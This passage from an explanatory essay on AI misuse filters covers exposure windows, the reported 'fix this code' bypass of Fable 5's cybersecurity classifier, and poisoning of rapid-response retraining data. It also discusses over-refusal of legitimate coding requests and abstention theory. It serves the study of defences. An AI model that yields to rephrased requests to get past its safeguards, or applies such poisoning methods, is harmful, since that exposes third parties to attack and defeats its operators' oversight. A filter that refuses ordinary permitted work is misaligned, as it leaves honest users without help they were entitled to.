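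The formula assumes that attackers stop searching while a weakness is open. If they keep searching, and find weaknesses at random at an average rate of one every $D$ days, several can be open at once. The share of time with at least one open is then

$$1 - e^{-P/D}.$$

For $D = 30$ and $P = 3$ this is 9.5%, which is hardly different. When both times are 30 days, it is 63% instead of 50%.

A defender can estimate $D$ from the number of queries per discovery. If attackers needed 198,000 queries to find a weakness, as Cunningham and colleagues' testers did against Anthropic's final system, and together made 10,000 a day, they would find one about every 20 days. A 3-day repair would then leave the filter exposed about 13% of the time. At 100,000 queries a day, discovery would take 2 days and the share would rise to 60%. A popular service may therefore need to repair weaknesses much faster than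 an obscure one with the same filter.

$P$ starts when the attacker finds the weakness, which may be long before the defender hears of it. Quick retraining achieves little if an attacker has already used a weakness privately for six months. Peng and colleagues recommend monitoring, offering bug bounties and encouraging responsible disclosure. These work best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use much the same methods as attackers.

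The harm also depends on what attackers can do while a weakness is open. In the example, a spammer who sends mail at a steady rate gets about 9% of it through, which is a large improvement for the defender. But someone who needs fifty answers about a weapon can collect them in an afternoon, and a 33-day cycle gives him about eleven opportunities a year. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage. The method is better suited to misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, or to attackers who first try a jailbreak on something minor, which warns the defender.

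### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one reported weakness took a leading model out of service for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks.

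Researchers at Amazon reported a way around those filters. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how they gave Fable 5 software with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but produced repairs when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

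On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and noted that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

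Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which added to an existing problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article DeepLearning.AI published while the model was withdrawn, reports that several independent organisations had been unable to evaluate it fully because it refused some test prompts or passed them to an older model.

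The figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. It is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result for attacks that use the same strategy, which was also a reduction of over 99%. Their reduction for altered attacks was smaller. Anthropic gives no figure for other wordings of the request, although an attacker who found one phrase blocked would naturally try another.

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and denied that the researchers had found a jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the repairs every day, and "That is not a guardrail bypass." She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

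Kahn gives the opposing argument that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in other people's software. But Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker would have gained little from using Fable 5. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the one demonstration.

Moussouris was right that repairing this weakness would hurt defenders, as the additional false positives show. She went too far in saying that it could not be fixed, since Anthropic did block the reported technique, though only by refusing requests that honest programmers also make. Attackers and honest programmers can send the same words, so no filter that looks only at the request can separate them, however often the developers retrain it. Piet and colleagues assume that each prompt has one correct label that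 never changes, but in this case the experts disagreed on the label.

The episode also gives a rough idea of how long a repair can take. The government knew of the technique by 12 June, three days after the release, and Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days later. The retraining may have been quicker, since those 18 days included reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. If the company had left the old version online, attackers could have used the technique for at least 18 of the model's first 21 days. Withdrawing the model prevented any misuse during that time but also stopped all legitimate use, an extreme form of abstention.

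Anthropic has since tried to learn of weaknesses and respond to them faster. It opened a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks is meant to help it decide which to fix first. The company promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

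Developers can also retrain classifiers to correct false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update in which the company rewrote its biology classifier's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic then checked that the new version still caught harmful requests while allowing more legitimate ones. Rewriting the rules alone took several weeks, so the process was much slower than rapid response.

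By November, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" he thought such models required. This suggests that Anthropic does not trust rapid response to make up for a weak filter after release, which is sensible if a more capable model can do more damage in the few days before the filter is repaired.

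### Attackers who corrupt the updates

A defender who retrains on caught attacks trains the model on data that attackers wrote. Goodfellow noted that updates can ruin a model even when nobody intends it. Attackers can try to ruin the model on purpose through the data they write, which security researchers call poisoning.

Huang and colleagues tested data poisoning on a rapid response system. They assumed that the attacker could influence only the attack examples, not the harmless examples or the labels. Corrupting 1% of the training data made the system wrongly flag up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen kind, such as those in a particular format. In another test, the same amount of corruption made the system miss 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen in advance, and 98% of those that contained a close variant of it.

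Someone could use the first result to make a service useless for a particular group of people. When the researchers targeted five academic subjects in turn, the filter blocked an average of 78% of harmless questions on the chosen subject and 5% of those on other subjects. An operator who looked only at the overall false-positive rate might not notice. A high rate could also force the operator to loosen the filter, which would let more real attacks through.

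The second result makes repeated exploitation possible again, in a worse form, because an attacker who has corrupted an update already knows the weakness and does not have to search for it. He can use it on many different requests. In the formula for exposure, $D$ is close to zero because the repair itself introduces the next weakness.

The rates of 96% to 100% are among the highest in the study, and they come from the researchers' own version of the system, built around a publicly available filter. A company with more training data and stricter checks might be harder to attack. But generating variants, the step that makes rapid response effective, also leaves it vulnerable because it multiplies corrupted examples along with genuine ones. Huang and colleagues told the developers they thought were affected before publishing.

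One of the two remedies tested was to have a language model inspect each reported attack before it entered the retraining process. The model missed about 10% of the corrupted examples and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. This is useful, but an attacker could compensate by submitting about ten times as many examples, unless the operator also limits how many it accepts from one source. Removing only the corrupted part of a flagged example was unreliable, so discarding the whole example may be safer.

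The second remedy was to generate the variants with a model trained to resist manipulation. In a test that targeted questions about law, this reduced false positives from 98% to zero. But the researchers used only fixed attacks, and they expect attackers who adapt to the model to do better, as they have against similar defences. They did not test this remedy against the attack that causes false negatives.

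Operators can also test each new version before release. An average over all traffic may hide false positives on a narrow subject, so operators need separate sets of harmless requests for many subjects and formats to find them. A deliberately planted false negative is harder to find because the tester does not know which feature triggers it. Keeping the previous version lets operators return to it quickly, but returning to it also restores the weakness that the update fixed.

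Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well enough to remain useful, and resist manipulation of its training data all at once. Their experiments do not prove that this is impossible in principle, but careful checks take time. If attackers need 30 days to find a weakness and the checks lengthen the repair from 3 days to 6, attackers have a usable weakness 17% of the time instead of 9%. An operator can avoid part of this delay by blocking the reported attack with a simple text pattern on the first day, while the developers check the training data and retrain the filter. A person can read such a pattern before it goes into service, but not the parameters of a retrained filter. Judging by Peng and colleagues' results, the pattern would stop most attacks of the same kind but fewer altered ones.

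## What can be proved about learning and abstaining

Experiments on retraining show how well it stops known attacks, but not how many more attacks will succeed. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, studies algorithms that receive inputs one at a time. Researchers in this field have proved limits on the total number of mistakes an algorithm makes, even when an opponent chooses every input. In each round, the opponent picks an input and the algorithm classifies it. The algorithm then receives the right answer and can change its rule before the next round.

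A learner's mistake bound is the largest number of mistakes that any sequence of inputs, however long, can cause. A static classifier that gets even one input wrong has no such bound, because the opponent can submit that input forever.

### Halving the list of rules

Suppose a defender has 1,024 candidate rules for recognising spam and knows that one of them is always right, but not which one. The learner classifies each message by a majority vote of the rules. When it receives the right answer, it eliminates every rule that voted wrongly. If the majority was wrong, at least half of the rules go, so after $k$ mistakes the number left is at most

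$$\frac{1024}{2^k}.$$

Ten mistakes leave only one rule. It must be the correct one, which the learner never eliminates, so there can be no eleventh mistake.

The attacker gains nothing by resending a misclassified message, because every remaining rule classifies it correctly. With 10,000 queries he can cause at most 10 errors, compared with about 9,951 against Goodfellow's static classifier with a 2% error rate. The same limit holds for per-input attacks and universal patterns, since the proof does not depend on how the attacker chooses his inputs.

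Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only one mistake to the bound, so a list of about a million rules allows 20 mistakes. But a neural network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. The halving algorithm's bound would then be 16 billion mistakes, and no computer could take a vote among all the possible settings.

### Littlestone's general bound

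In 1987 Nick Littlestone found a mistake bound that also applies to infinite collections of rules. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, explain the bound with a tree of inputs. An opponent first gives the learner the input at the root. Whatever the learner answers, the opponent declares the opposite answer correct and follows that answer's branch to the next input. The opponent can continue as long as at least one rule in the collection agrees with every answer declared correct so far.

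The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path agrees with some rule. Littlestone's algorithm makes at most this many mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee substantially fewer. Littlestone's algorithm gives the answer that would leave the remaining rules with the larger dimension, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

This dimension is infinite for some simple rules. Consider a filter that scores each message between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a cutoff, which can be any number in that range. The opponent always picks a score halfway between the highest one known to be harmless and the lowest one known to be spam. Either label is consistent with some cutoff, so he can make the learner wrong every time. If there were only 1,024 possible cutoffs, he could force at most ten mistakes.

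### What the assumptions cost

The learner can correct a mistake only after it finds out the right answer. If the defender checks messages in batches of 1,000, an attacker can repeat each mistake until the end of the batch, and the limit for 1,024 rules rises from 10 errors to 10,000. If nobody reports the spam that gets through, the learner never changes its rule and is no better than a static classifier.

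The other assumption is that one of the candidate rules is always right. If none is, halving can eventually eliminate them all. A common alternative, multiplicative weights, gives each rule a weight and lowers it after each error instead of eliminating the rule. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, gives the standard bound for this method. With $N$ rules and $T$ rounds, the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

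$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows 186 more mistakes than the best rule makes. But the best rule may make many mistakes. The learner can recover from a repeated mistake only if at least one candidate rule classifies that input correctly. If none does, an attacker can send the same message 10,000 times, and the learner may be wrong every time without exceeding the bound.

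### Reacting to attacks with a limited budget

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) examined whether a defender who only reacts to attacks must do worse than one who plans ahead. They used multiplicative weights to allocate a security manager's budget.

In their model, an attack is a series of steps, such as breaking into a web server and moving from there to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. Spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker but never blocks it completely. In each round, the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget and chooses an attack, which the defender then observes. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the possible steps and gradually moves money towards the steps that attackers have used.

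Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows every weakness in advance but can never change the allocation. Let $B$ be the budget, $E$ the number of possible steps and $T$ the number of attacks, and suppose that each unit spent on a step costs the attacker one unit to overcome. The attacker's average profit per attack is then higher against the reactive defender by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln E}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln E + 1)}{T}.$$

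With 100 steps, this is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks it still exceeds the whole budget, so the defender has to survive a long period of learning.

The reactive defender can also do better than a planner who has misjudged the attackers. If a software company finds five equally serious flaws, a planner might spend equally on each, while the reactive defender concentrates on the one that attackers use. Barth and colleagues warn against overreacting to the latest attack, and advise considering all past attacks but giving older ones less weight.

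The result requires that the defender can observe attacks, move the budget freely and survive each attack. The last condition rules out cases where one success is catastrophic, such as a chatbot giving someone a complete recipe for a weapon. Even when all three hold, the reactive defender only matches the best fixed allocation, which may still leave attacks profitable. The model also omits, by design, the repair of individual flaws. It could help an operator divide analysts among several kinds of attack, but not judge whether a retrained filter will work.

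### Learning from successful attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) bounds the number of successful attacks directly. Unlike most defences against per-input attacks, it does not assume that the developers know which alterations the attacker can make, such as slight changes to each pixel. In its setting, the attacker knows the learner's current rule, receives a random ordinary input and alters it. The learner sees only the altered input, classifies it and then receives the right answer.

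The number of successful attacks cannot exceed the learner's mistake bound, because that bound holds for every possible sequence of inputs. With 1,024 candidate rules, at most ten attacks can succeed, even if the attacker keeps inventing new methods.

More ordinary training data cannot always replace this experience. For a filter with $n$ possible cutoffs, Montasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can force a number of successes proportional to $\log n$, even if the learner is given the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. For other collections of rules, there is a large gap between the upper and lower bounds they prove on the number of successful attacks.

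A developer can also finish learning before release by running an attack program against the current rule, updating the rule after each success, and releasing the first version that survives enough attempts in a row. With 1,024 candidate rules, surviving about 540 attempts gives 95% confidence that the same program would succeed less than 1% of the time on new inputs. But this success rate is again an average over random starting points, and because the released version is static, an attacker can still repeat any failure that remains. A different attack program might also succeed much more often.

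Rapid response resembles the version that keeps learning, but that version's guarantee does not apply to it. Halving never restores a rule it has eliminated, whereas a neural network retrained on new attacks may repeat old mistakes. Nobody has shown that the usual training methods have a useful mistake bound for large networks.

### Abstaining on a known set of inputs

A learner that can abstain can have guarantees even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, because those guarantees depend instead on the VC dimension, which is often much smaller. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. For cutoff rules it is 1, because no cutoff can block the lower of two scores and allow the higher one.

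Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, start from the observation that an adversary can simply repeat any error he finds. They let the learner see the whole set of test inputs, without the right answers, before deciding which ones to classify. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on labelled examples. The attacker, who has full knowledge of $h$, then replaces any number of the test inputs.
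2. It looks for another rule that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.
3. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, then searches again until it finds no such rule.

The correct rule is among the candidates and agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the correct rule would qualify in step 2, so the search could not have ended. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and new ordinary inputs come from the same distribution, so it is unlikely to reject many of them.

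There are two kinds of error in this setting: misclassifying a test input, and rejecting an ordinary input that the attacker left alone. Rejecting the attacker's inputs is free. With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and VC dimension $d$, the share of each kind of error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $d$ is 10 and $n$ is a million, this limit is about 2%. The guarantee is useful when the attacker controls much of the test set, but an attacker who sends only 1% of the inputs could succeed with every one of them without exceeding the limit. On a busy service, even a large spam campaign might make up only 1% of the inputs.

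Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each, changing one pixel slightly in every copy. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, a neural network that can abstain but does not look at the test set first, reportedly had an error rate of 77%. This figure probably covers only the copies, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters. A simpler method related to Rejectron, which learned to tell training images from test images, made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. Its task was easy, however, because half of the test set consisted of near-copies of only eight images.

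The algorithm is impractical for large neural networks. A network with a VC dimension of a million would need about 7 billion labelled examples, and as many test inputs, to lower the limit to 10%. For some collections of rules, it is impossible to do much better, because the errors cannot fall faster than in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The algorithm also has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset, which nobody knows how to do reliably for large networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the training data, learning in this setting is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

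The guarantee also assumes that one candidate rule is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 0.5% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the rates of misclassification and wrongful rejection will both stay below 2.5%. The operator also has to collect the inputs before classifying them, which may suit a website that reviews uploaded images once a day, but not a chatbot that has to answer immediately.

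### Abstaining on a mixed stream

Goel and colleagues removed the need to see the inputs in advance. In each round, the attacker either lets an ordinary input through or injects one of his own. Without knowing which, the learner classifies the input or abstains, then receives the correct label. Every misclassification counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

Cutoff rules show why this helps. The learner abstains on any score between the highest one known to be harmless and the lowest one known to be spam. It is always right outside this gap, so it never makes a mistake. The attacker can inject scores inside the gap, but the gap narrows when the learner gets the right answers for them. After $n$ ordinary messages, the chance that the next one falls inside the gap is at most about $2/n$. Over 10,000 ordinary messages, this adds up to fewer than 20 expected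 abstentions. Without abstention, the attacker could have caused 10,000 mistakes.

For more complicated rules, a learner that abstained whenever it was uncertain might almost never answer. The general algorithm therefore sometimes answers when it is uncertain. It keeps the rules that agree with all the answers so far and calculates the probability that $k$ random ordinary inputs could still have every combination of answers under these rules. For each new input, it calculates how much of this probability would remain if each of the two possible answers were correct. If at least 60% would remain either way, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave the higher probability. A mistake then removes at least 40% of the probability, much as a mistake in halving removes half of the rules. When the probability becomes very small, the learner continues with $k-1$.

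This algorithm needs to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Over $T$ rounds, it makes at most about $d^2\ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines the calculations for all values of $k$ into one measure, which reduces the limit on mistakes to a constant multiple of $d\ln T$. The table compares the guarantees for a stream of a million inputs. The last two rows omit unknown constant factors, so they show only the rough scale.

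| Guarantee | Knows the ordinary distribution? | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, $d = 10$ | Yes | 1,400 | 60 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, $d = 10$ | Yes | 480 | 2 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, $d = 10$, injections fixed in advance | No | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Montasser, linear classifier with 10 features, any attacker | No | 5,300 | 76,000 |

The first two rows are less practical than they look. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that a naive way of obtaining the necessary probabilities would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. If the exponent were exactly $d$, this example would require $10^{60}$ samples.

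They also prove that even for some rules with a VC dimension of 1, a learner that does not know the distribution must make mistakes and wrongful abstentions whose total grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. In the proof, the attacker divides the stream into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, only one of which contains ordinary inputs. The learner cannot tell which, so abstaining may reject ordinary inputs, while answering risks a mistake in every block.

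*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee of this kind for every collection of rules with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible tradeoff between the two errors when the attacker fixes his injections in advance. If the learner allows about $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes, it must accept up to about $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions. With $d = 10$ and a million inputs, reducing the mistakes from about 1,000 to 32 would raise the abstentions from 10,000 to over 300,000.

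A test set attacker chooses his inputs as he goes, based on which ones the classifier gets wrong. When the learner does not know the distribution of ordinary inputs, guarantees against such an attacker exist only for some collections of rules. For a linear classifier with ten features, Blanchard and colleagues prove a limit far larger than a million, which is no help on a stream of a million inputs. Montasser's limit is lower, but it still allows the learner to wrongly reject 7.6% of the stream.

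Montasser also drops the assumption that one rule is always right. The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* had already done this for cutoff rules with random labelling errors, and had corrected some of the arguments in Goel and colleagues' paper. Montasser's learner uses pairs of rules that enclose a candidate from both sides. Each pair answers only when its two rules agree, so it never makes a mistake on an input that the candidate gets right. The learner chooses among the pairs using multiplicative weights. The bound on its mistakes is only relative to the best candidate's mistakes, so an attacker can still repeat an input that every candidate gets wrong.

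Both Montasser and Blanchard and colleagues also cover a learner that receives no answer after abstaining. The learner must still receive an answer after every input it classifies, and a spam filter usually doesn't.

Montasser extends the guarantees for attackers who react and an unknown distribution from linear classifiers to neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. But the limits grow with the size of the network. For 1,000 input features and 1,000 such units, which is tiny by current standards, the limit on mistakes is at least 28 million, again leaving out constant factors. That is no help for a stream of a million inputs, which can't produce more than a million mistakes. The computation is also impractical, because even for a linear classifier with ten features, the learner might have to keep weights for around $10^{73}$ pairs of rules.
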